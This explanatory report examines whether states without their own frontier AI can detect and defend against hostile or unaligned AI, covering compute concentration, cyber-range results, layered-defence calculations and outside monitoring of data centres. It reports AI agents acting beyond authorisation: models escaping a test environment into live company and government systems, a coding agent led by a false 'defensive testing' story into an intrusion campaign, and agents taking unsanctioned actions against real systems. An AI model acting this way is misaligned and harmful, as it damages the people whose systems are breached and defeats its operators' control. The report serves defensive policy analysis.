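# Can a state without its own AI detect and defend against hostile or unaligned AI?

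## What the question asks, and which states it concerns

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A few companies in the United States and China build them. Governments elsewhere are affected by what these models can do, which now includes breaking into computer networks, but mostly have no legal power over the companies. The question is whether such a government could detect an AI working against it and defend itself, and how much AI of its own it would need to do so.

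Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point to two events that turned this question from a hypothetical one into a practical one. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. In June 2026 an American export order led the same company to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. Attackers therefore already use frontier AI, defenders can lose access to it within days, and a country could face both problems at once. Woodward and Rogoyski do not call this an emergency, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, but they expect the exposure to grow as the models improve.

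From here on, a "state without its own AI" is one that hosts no developer of frontier models and cannot train a frontier model, though it may buy, borrow or run models that others made. The "producer states" are the United States and China.

### Models, weights, providers and agents

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for a given input. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text, code and images and set the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Running the finished model, called inference, applies the weights to a new request without changing them.

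Training a frontier model takes far more money and hardware than running one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass a billion dollars by 2027. The usual unit, a cluster of 100,000 specialised chips, costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. They estimate that running existing models for sensitive government work costs tens to low hundreds of millions.

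Because the weights are only data, anyone who has a copy and enough computers can run the model without asking its developer. Some companies publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. One example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Other companies, called providers, keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. The customer sends requests over the internet and gets answers back but never holds the model, so the provider can read a request, refuse it or close the account.

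An agent is a model connected to software tools. A program gives the model a goal, runs each command the model writes, and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next command. This loop can run for hundreds of steps with little or no human direction. An agent with the right tools can therefore attempt to break into a network, rather than just explain how to do it, as a chatbot can.

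### A ladder of national capability

States differ a good deal in how much of this they control. The table sets out five levels of control, with rough order-of-magnitude costs from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Rung | What the state holds | Indicative cost | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of AI | Staff and conventional software | None | Nothing in AI |
| Buying access | An account with a provider | Fees for use | The consent of the provider and of the provider's government |
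| Running open-weight models | A copy of the weights on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips, and other people's future releases |
| Adapting open-weight models | A copy trained further on national data | Single-digit millions of dollars per model, besides the computers | The above, and whatever the original training put into the model |
| Training frontier models | Its own weights at the leading edge | Hundreds of millions of dollars per model, rising into the billions | Advanced chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories |

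Even states on the top rung are not self-sufficient, as the last column indicates. Hosting a data centre does not put a country on any particular rung either, because defence depends on whose models run there and who can turn them off. Kenya, for example, is using its geothermal energy to attract a data centre, but with foreign partners, platforms and hardware.

Singapore is on the fourth rung. It is one of five countries whose government-backed projects build on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). That paper is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that keeps an index of such projects. Adapting someone else's model is the common choice. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which presents the index, lists 25 model projects that disclose what they started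 from, and 14 of them used Llama, from the American company Meta.

South Korea is harder to place, because it trains models from scratch but still falls well short of the frontier. A consortium under SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights, on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips in about 73 days. The model uses only 33 billion of its weights at a time and was trained on about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words). A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, which gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations for one pass through the data. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, about fifty times higher. Switzerland is in a similar position. Its model, Apertus, performs below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than from one of Meta's models.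 Models like these are good enough for some jobs, and nobody abroad can switch them off.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) count a state as hosting no frontier developer if no developer headquartered there has trained a model above California's threshold for training compute. France and Canada are the boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere release general-purpose models, but estimates of the compute they used put both below the threshold.

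The United Kingdom is hard to classify for a different reason. Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Whether the UK "hosts" a frontier developer therefore depends on whether one counts the laboratory or its owner. For defence, control is the more useful test. The June 2026 export order covered foreign persons everywhere, and Anthropic's own foreign employees needed an exemption before they could work with the more specialised of the two models again. A similar order to Google could presumably apply to engineers in London. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) treats the UK as one of many middle powers trying to gain some influence over AI, a field dominated by the United States and China.

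That seems right for most purposes, with one large qualification: although the UK is best thought of as a state without its own AI, it is unusually good at examining other people's. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, and in July 2026 it published an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability jointly with its American counterpart. Few governments can do that. The ladder has no rung for this ability because testing a model and building one are separate skills. Testing is also much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent evaluation, including the trained staff it needs, costs tens of millions of dollars a year.

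It is hard to say how many governments use no AI at all. The CNAS index finds government-backed AI projects in 67 countries, about a third of the world's total. The other governments may still buy access to AI, and their officials may be using chatbots with or without approval.

### How concentrated the frontier is

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's computing power for frontier AI, and that the fifty highest-ranked models are all American or Chinese. Both figures come from the CNAS index and need careful interpretation.

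The August 2026 edition of the index makes the claim about models more loosely, referring to "virtually all" of the top-ranked ones. It relies on a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. On 22 November 2026, models from Google, Meta and Anthropic held the first fifteen places on that leaderboard, run by Arena (2026). No OpenAI model was among them, although OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July. Votes on everyday chat are some evidence of who builds good models, but very little evidence of which model is the most dangerous.

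The 90% figure for computing power comes from data that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, published in mid-2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about 75% of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's newer estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI*, is somewhat lower, with 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. This estimate is based on customs and production records rather than a list of large machines, so the two are not strictly comparable. The Chinese share is the less certain part of any such estimate, because Epoch AI's median guess is that smuggled chips make up around a third of China's total.

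On either count, all other countries together have between a tenth and a fifth of the world's AI computing power. They may control less than that, because foreign companies can own the machines in a country. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, including machines outside the United States.

Government investment has done little to close the gap. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the government-backed investment that CNAS could find, and outside the ten largest spenders a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. That is enough to run good open-weight models domestically, but not to develop frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the two producers is credibly on course to do so. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*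 (2026) likewise argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI individually, but that several together could preserve some freedom of choice.

However, better training methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can usually build something like last year's model at a fraction of last year's price. How much this helps depends on how much worse last year's model is. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and the cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". A state on the middle rungs loses little by staying there if the premium is small. But if it is large while progress is fast, the producers have both the means and a motive to ration access, and states further down have few substitutes.

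### Three threats

People who worry about dangerous AI often have different dangers in mind, and a defence against one may do little about another.

The most familiar threat is an enemy who uses AI as a tool, which we call hostile AI. The standard example is the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators built a control program around a commercial coding agent, told the model that it was doing defensive security testing, and left it an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. Only a small number of the roughly thirty attempted intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the output because the model made up some of its findings. A government or a gang is behind an attack like this, so the victim can respond with the usual measures, including sanctions,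 prosecution and retaliation.

An AI can also do harm that neither its developer nor its operator wanted, and this report calls such an AI "unaligned". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company took to be an isolated test environment, had obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. UA.News' *Sztuczna inteligencja staje się zagrożeniem dla bezpieczeństwa narodowego* (2026) recounts that an OpenAI agent had also entered a Medicare statistics portal of the Australian government in June. Schwab and colleagues note that AISI recorded nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

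Woodward and Rogoyski object to the headlines about models "going rogue". They say the OpenAI models followed instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the failure lay with the people who removed the safeguards and did not isolate the environment properly. This is a fair point about blame, and it suggests that the remedy lies with those people too. But an AI can still be unaligned in the sense that it acts against its operators' intentions, even if it has no motive of its own. When no enemy is involved, the victim has nobody to deter, and the quickest way to stop the intrusion may be to phone the developer, if the victim can work out which one is responsible.

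The last danger is that a state adopts a foreign model that turns out to be unaligned. Someone may have planted the fault deliberately, or training may have produced it by accident. In a mild example, Moonshot warns in its release notes for Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. Such decisions are a nuisance in an office assistant, but they could do serious damage in a system that reads a ministry's security logs and can change its network settings. That system would also have access that an outside attacker could not easily get. States without their own AI are especially exposed because almost every capable model they could use for defence comes from abroad.

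In practice, hostile and unaligned AI overlap. An enemy's agent may exceed its orders, and an enemy may get in through an imported model. The victim will often see only an unfamiliar login or an odd flow of data, and will have to decide what to do before knowing which kind of threat it faces.

### The tasks of defence

Defence against these threats involves several fairly different jobs, and some may need much more AI than others. Before any attack, a state wants to know what others are building, first by observing from outside without anyone's permission, and later through inspections, if the producers ever agree to them. It has to detect intrusions on its own networks and find out whether an AI was responsible and, if so, whose. It should harden its systems in advance, and it needs a way to stop an attack in progress and recover afterwards. If any of these jobs requires AI that the state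 cannot build, it must get that AI from others on terms that will hold in a crisis, and then test whether the AI can be trusted.

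## Which defensive tasks need AI as capable as the attacker's

There are two nearly opposite views on how much AI a defender needs. According to the equal-capability argument, a state can detect and resist an AI only with another AI about as capable, and a state that cannot get one will lose however well it does everything else. The alternative is selective defence, in which a state builds or borrows only the capabilities that particular tasks need and hopes that ordinary software, trained staff and somewhat older models will be enough for the rest.

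### The equal-capability argument

People usually assert this argument in a sentence, but it has several parts:

1. Speed: an AI can carry out an attack faster than people can notice it and respond.
2. Cost: copies of an AI can attack many targets at once for little money, while skilled defenders are scarce.
3. Variation: each copy can change its methods as it goes, so fixed rules written from past attacks will miss it.
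4. Unfamiliar methods: a very capable AI may use techniques that a weaker defender would not recognise, even with the evidence in front of it.
5. Therefore only an AI about as capable as the attacker's can detect and resist it.

Attacks that vary are harder to stop, as Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) explain. Older automated attacks, such as worms and botnets, do the same thing on every machine they infect, so defenders can stop every copy once they have a patch or a signature (a recognisable trace of a known attack). Defenders lose that advantage against an agent that adapts at each step. An early example is LAMEHUG, malicious software that Russian state-sponsored hackers used against Ukraine in 2025. It got its attack commands from a language model while it ran, instead of carrying prewritten ones.

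*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, gives the clearest statement of the premise about unfamiliar methods. The United States used to be able to judge from its own research what rivals might invent, because everyone relied on the same science and a limited number of experts. The paper's example of how this has changed is factoring, the mathematical problem that protects some kinds of encryption. A team of six specialists might cost a million dollars a year and produce one promising idea. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, and although most would be worthless, only one has to work. The paper argues that no theory predicts what 100,000 such agents would find, so a country has to run them to find out. A state without its own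 AI cannot do this on anything like that scale.

Some people hold the conclusion much more strongly than others. NCSC, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, judged in 2025 that keeping pace with frontier AI would almost certainly be critical to resilience over the coming decade. It also expected a divide between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. This is a fairly mild version of the conclusion, because a country can keep pace by using models that others built. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) goes further and calls for American "overmatch", meaning clear superiority, with defences that act at machine speed. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber defence to the US government, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

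The strongest version of the argument is conditional. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, if frontier systems become powerful enough to threaten the state's monopoly on violence, and America cannot be relied on to share them, a country either owns such a system or is at the mercy of those who do. Leicht accepts this inference but counts himself among the critics who dispute its premises, and he still prefers access deals and mutual dependence to a national project. His claim is also about national power in general rather than the particular defensive tasks considered here.

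### What attacking AI can do

The best public measurements come from AISI, which builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and lets models attack them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, NCSC reported in March 2026 that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a realistic company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that imitates a small, weakly defended company and would take a human expert about twenty hours.

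AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate Windows domains (groups of machines and accounts under common control) for its offices, administrators and researchers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some of the protections, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on each machine that blocks malicious behaviour. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and NCSC helped review the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The models started with a machine that had network access, but they had no password. Their only goal was to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's chief administrator account.

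Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's simulation in all twelve runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the simulation and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

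These results strongly support the cost premise, since at $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for about six thousand attempts. They also give some support to the premises about variation and unfamiliar methods, because the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges.

These results provide much less evidence about speed. Fifteen hours would give a security team a long time to notice an intruder, but AISI ran only automated protection on Zero Energy's network, with no team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond. For that reason, Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

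The attacker had other advantages. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. It had also switched off a Windows feature that isolates passwords, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked recent patches. By mistake, a router also accepted forged connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so the models could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

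Still, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and many real networks are less well defended. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that AISI regards the results as a minimum, and better tools or a human guide could raise them. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security, found that the model succeeded on 39% of Irregular's hard challenges and none of its elite ones.

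Attacks outside the laboratory look more ordinary. NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The weaknesses involved were not new, and the tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary intruders lacked. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* summarises NCSC's view that the tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. NCSC's annual report also found that 88% of incidents in large organisations began by one of four familiar routes, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

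That supports the cost premise well, but it is rather weak evidence that attackers are not using unfamiliar methods. Organisations can only report the attacks they notice, so any attack that used a method nobody recognised would be missing from the count.

### The case for selective defence

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Speed, cost and variation are reasons to automate defence and stop relying on lists of known attacks, but not to match the attacker's intelligence. For example, a simple program can disconnect a computer within a second when it starts encrypting thousands of files, whoever or whatever gave the command. Only the premise about unfamiliar methods is directly about capability, and it matters much more for some tasks than for others.

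Recognising damage is often easier than causing it. Breaking into a payroll system may take great skill, but noticing that the payments no longer match the staff list takes only arithmetic. A program can also keep a short mathematical fingerprint of every important file and check the files against these fingerprints each night. Any change to a file alters its fingerprint, however clever the method. Fingerprints work poorly against spying, though, because copying a file leaves it unchanged. Easy checking also helps attackers because, as Generous and colleagues observe, trying enormous numbers of ideas is worthwhile when one can quickly tell which worked.

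The defender also decides which machines connect to which, what they record, and how quickly anything can happen on them. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) lists several steps in an attack that AI cannot easily speed up. For example, an attacker has to wait for somebody to open a phishing email, and cannot move stolen files out faster than the network allows. Defenders can slow an attack further by requiring a person's approval for risky actions, limiting transfers, or locking accounts after failed logins. Attackers also often move more slowly than they could, to avoid setting off alarms.

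Repairs also favour the defender because a patch protects against every attacker who would have used the flaw. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known of it, and Google's warning led to a fix before they could use it. Finding the flaw took an advanced AI, but a government without any AI could install the update. But Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that models already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and NCSC now advises fixing them within hours.

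Finally, a defender can deceive an attacking AI at little expense. Armies have long used dummy tanks to draw fire from expensive weapons, and an AI also acts on what it observes. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed, a false story was enough to get a frontier model to cooperate. A defender can similarly set up a fake administrator account. No employee has a reason to use it, so any login is suspicious, and interpreting it doesn't require a capable model. However, a capable agent may learn to avoid such traps, and an attacker can also use false evidence to fool a defender's AI.

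Some evidence suggests that even modest AI can help a defender considerably. Woodward and Rogoyski cite IBM's 2024 study of data breaches, in which organisations that used security AI and automation extensively saved an average of more than two million dollars per incident. The tools of 2024 were far weaker than today's frontier models. However, organisations that buy such tools may also be richer and better run, so the tools may not account for all of the savings. Haigh's advice after Zero Energy is perhaps stronger evidence. He said that the tools, standards and frameworks needed to resist AI attacks already exist, and that only the urgency of using them is new.

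On this evidence, defenders least need a matching AI for tasks with a clear right answer they can write down in advance, such as restoring a backup, refusing an unapproved connection or checking a file against its fingerprint. Sorting thousands of alerts falls in between, since a good model helps but an older one may be enough. The task most likely to need an AI as capable as the attacker's is searching one's own software for unknown flaws, because the attacker is doing the same search and the better searcher finds what the other missed. Making sense of a wholly new kind of intrusion may also need one. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with NCSC, recommends advanced AI for hardening, detection and response, but it can be useful for these tasks without being necessary.

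### Who gains when both sides have better tools

The offence-defence balance is strategists' term for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, argued in 2017 that this balance depends on what it costs to create and manage a capable organisation, and that these costs differ between actors, as Woodward and Rogoyski summarise her. She criticised as too simple the common view that attackers have the advantage in computing because they need only one way in while the defender must guard everything. Her main case was Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which very likely cost the attackers much more than the defenders.

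Slayton's point applies to buying AI as well as to resisting it. Having a model as capable as the attacker's would not make a state as well organised as the attacker. For example, a ministry that does not know which computers it owns cannot patch them all, whichever model found the flaws.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) models what happens when both sides invest more in an invasion or in attacks on software. In both cases, the extra investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. To see why, suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability f, and the defender fixes the flaws it finds. The attacker can then use, on average, 100 × f × (1 − f) flaws. That is 9 if each side finds a tenth of the flaws, 25 if each finds half, and 9 again if each finds nine-tenths, because the defender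 has then fixed almost all of them.

In the same example, if the attacker finds nine-tenths of the flaws and the defender still finds only a tenth, the attacker has 81 to use. So the equal-capability argument is largely right for this task. But a government writes little of its own software. For products such as Windows, the manufacturer searches for flaws and can usually get frontier AI to do it. A state without its own AI is most exposed in software that only it uses, such as an old tax system, and in other software before it has installed other people's fixes.

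Woodward and Rogoyski take a position between the two arguments. They think access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and they warn that a country cut off by price, infrastructure or an export order would sit "on the trailing edge", like an underfunded organisation with old equipment. They recommend running models at home, negotiating access and investing in basic security, but they do not conclude that every state must own a frontier model. They also point out that any organisation can use its own machines to practise containing a dangerous AI.

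A commentary for RUSI, a London defence research institute, suggests another reason to doubt that matching the attacker's AI is enough. If both sides can find flaws equally well, the advantage depends on what people can still do better than AI, such as recruiting an insider or interfering with physical equipment. A state could buy an equal model and still be beaten at these tasks.

### Lohn's model of layered defence

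Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has calculated some of the numbers that help determine whether a weaker defender can hold out. He considers a network protected by several layers, such as passwords, restricted permissions and monitoring, all of which an attacker must get past.

In the simplest version, each layer fails with probability p. One attacker gets through n layers with probability pⁿ, and the chance that at least one of N independent attackers gets through is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. Lohn gives the example of ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time. The chance that at least one of five attackers gets through all ten is only about one in a thousand. To keep the risk at that level against a million times as many attackers, the defender needs sixteen or seventeen more layers. This is a small increase compared with the increase in attackers,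 but it is still a lot of extra security for an office, and Lohn acknowledges that extra defences can annoy users and slow their work.

In another version, no layer has to stop the attacker. Each one delays the attacker for a time τ while the defender discovers intruders at a rate λ, so the chance of getting through n layers unnoticed is e^(−λτn). With ten layers and λτ equal to 1, the attacker has about one chance in 22,000. If the attacker becomes ten times faster and the defender does not, this rises to 37%. If both become ten times faster, a single attack is no more likely to succeed, although a faster attacker can make more attacks. The speed premise is therefore important, but it concerns relative speed. A defender can offset the attacker's gain in speed by detecting intruders faster, which may take AI, or by making each layer slower to pass, which may require only an approval rule.

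Lohn then combines the two for attackers who learn. Such an attacker keeps trying until a layer breaks, and the layer stays broken, but each failed try gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker.

A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose each try passes a layer with probability p, and the defender catches each failed try with probability d, which ends the attack. A try can then succeed, fail and end the attack, or fail unnoticed and leave the attacker free to try again. Writing P for the chance of eventually passing the layer gives

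P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P,

and solving for P gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

Suppose p is 0.1. If the defender catches one failed try in a hundred, P is about 0.92, and the attacker has about a 65% chance (0.92⁵) of passing five such layers. If the defender catches one in ten, P falls to 0.53 and the chance of passing all five falls to 4%, even though the layers themselves are no stronger. The table also gives the chance that at least one of fifty independent attackers succeeds.

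| Layers | Failed tries caught | One attacker succeeds | At least one of fifty succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100 | 65% | Almost certain |
| 5 | 1 in 10 | 4% | 87% |
| 5 | 1 in 3 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.2% | 8% |

Both arguments have some support. Better detection helps a great deal, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues also stress, and the same formula applies whether the detector is a frontier model or a fake account. But a defence that stops 96% of attacks will probably fail if attacks are easy enough to repeat fifty times. To bring the overall risk back below 10%, the defender has to catch about a third of failed tries or double its layers of defence.

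Lohn's formula is more optimistic than this. It uses the average number of failed tries per layer, so it leaves out the lucky attackers who break a layer before the defender has had many chances to detect them. For the two five-layer cases at the top of the table, it gives 64% and 0.9%. The difference is much larger in his main example, which has fifteen layers, about twenty tries to break each, a 5% chance of detection per try and a hundred thousand attackers. Lohn puts the chance of at least one breach below 5%, but it is about 99% if luck varies between attackers. Seven more layers would bring it back below 5%, so Lohn is still right that a modest number of extra layers can offset a huge number of attackers, though the defender needs more layers than he calculated.

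How well this calculation applies to a real network depends on several assumptions. The most doubtful is that the layers are independent. At Zero Energy, one faulty router let the models bypass the outer machines, in effect removing a layer, and a stolen administrator password can open several layers at once. The calculation also assumes that catching an attempt ends the attack, which is untrue if the alert arrives at night and nobody reads it. Nobody has measured p and d for a government network. Raising d also usually causes more false alarms.

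Other simplifications make things look worse for the defender than they are. Lohn leaves out that a repair made after one attack also stops other attackers who relied on the same flaw. He also assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently, which is questionable. His earlier paper, *Defense in Depth* (2019), finds that a defender can manage with substantially less when attackers' chances depend on one another. Fifty copies of one model may well try much the same things, and so behave more like one attacker with a 4% chance than like fifty. They can also all succeed together, as they did at Zero Energy.

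### An attacker far beyond human ability

So far the attacker has been roughly as good as a skilled human team, but cheaper and more persistent. AISI's measurements suggest that this may not last. It found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. In July, AISI also found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on its cyber tests. Attackers can therefore probably match the leading models' current abilities within a year by using open-weight models, which have no provider to refuse their requests.

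In the simplified case, a far more capable attacker has a much higher p. If p is 0.9, the attacker has a 59% chance of passing five layers even when the defender catches every failed try. Cutting that to 4% would take about thirty-one layers and perfect detection. The premise about unfamiliar methods is a serious problem for the defender here. A detector that relies on mistakes is little use against an attacker that makes few of them, and the successful steps may look like normal work.

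Much of selective defence would then fail, including most alerts and probably most decoys. Defences that do not depend on outwitting the attacker would still work. An AI cannot remotely delete a backup that is disconnected from every network, or remotely adjust a mechanical valve that limits pressure in a pipe. Hospitals and benefit offices that can work on paper for a week have that long to recover. Even these defences are vulnerable through the people who maintain them, since an AI that is very good at persuasion might convince someone to reconnect the backup.

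The equal-capability argument may be right that only a comparable AI could recognise such an attacker, but a government could not easily check the work of a defender so far beyond its understanding. If that defender were unaligned, it would already be inside the network with permission to change it. For a state without its own AI, the defender would also belong to someone else. Leicht's conditional is most plausible here, because an AI that could defeat any network could probably threaten a state in other ways, and an equally good cyber defence would address only some of those threats.

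## Watching AI development abroad without inspections

A state without its own AI would want to know early who is building frontier models, how quickly, and what the models will be able to do. Without inspections, it has to rely on what it can see, buy or hear from outside.

The largest AI projects are easy to see. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes warehouses of chips that use as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years. A state needs little or no advanced AI to watch them. But satellites can't photograph the models, which are the source of the danger.

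### From a photograph to an estimate

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and much of the equipment that removes the heat sits outdoors. This equipment makes large data centers easy to find, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Analysts look for it in satellite images, then use permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity.

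Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good example. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts its computing equipment at 237 megawatts, with about as much computing power as 199,000 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power.) An outsider can then work out the most that the site could train. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If training achieves 40% of that, ninety days of continuous work comes to

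199,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations,

or about six times the threshold in California's law.

This is only a ceiling, because the operator could use the same chips to answer customers' questions during the ninety days. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses the site, but labels that guess "speculative". In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. The number of operations is also a rough guide to how good a model will be, because training methods keep improving.

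Learning what an unreleased model can do is even harder. Lohn (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that China could not try out Anthropic's Mythos and would have to steal it to discover its abilities. China has large intelligence services and its own frontier developers, so having comparable AI evidently doesn't solve this problem.

Outsiders also cannot see how a company uses its models internally. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's systems in July were running in an internal test, and a satellite over the data centre would have recorded nothing unusual. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers a future in which a Chinese equivalent of Mythos stays inside laboratories and ministries, and everyone else hears only rumours.

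### Chips, electricity and people

Satellite images are the cheapest evidence to collect. The European Union's Sentinel satellites provide free images, and Epoch AI (2025) released its data for free, including images it had commissioned. Other kinds of evidence can fill some of the gaps, but their prices vary widely. The costs in this table are rough.

| Sign | Cost to a small state | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
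|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing at low resolution; hundreds to a few thousand dollars for a sharp new image | Location, building progress and approximate power | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Electricity records | A foreign utility's cooperation, or a spy | Large, steady loads | Whether the load is AI |
| Chip shipments | A few analysts and some trade data | Who bought chips, and roughly how many | Smuggled chips, and where many chips end up |
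| Hiring and publications | A few analysts | Growing teams and research interests | Work that a company keeps secret |
| Insiders | Often years of effort, with legal and diplomatic risks | Abilities, internal use and plans | Whatever the source doesn't know or gets wrong |

Data centres can be hard to identify from their electricity use. They draw power steadily through the day and night, unlike most offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that American authorities have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, some using as much as 500 megawatts. Infrared satellite images may help, because a working data centre stays within a narrow temperature range all day, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. But they doubt that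 satellites can distinguish AI data centres from others.

Chip sales are a better guide to who has computing power than to where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for 15% of the chips. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest also asking the suppliers of other specialised components that data centres need.

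The figures for China are particularly uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* compares Chinese construction plans for more than 115,000 restricted chips with two senior American officials' estimate that the country had about 25,000. Individual contracts can be more informative. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, lists a contract at Minzu University of China for a facial recognition server. Such contracts show what buyers wanted the chips for, but buyers who want to hide this can stop publishing them.

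A state can sometimes also learn from what foreign researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. The same inference is much weaker for AI, because companies also keep their methods secret for commercial reasons.

Insiders can answer questions that the other signs leave open. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* grants that leaks become more likely as more people know about a project, but doesn't consider this decisive. One of its headings, "Three can keep a secret if two are AIs", suggests the reason is that if AI does more of the research, fewer people need to know about it. A foreign government then has fewer potential sources.

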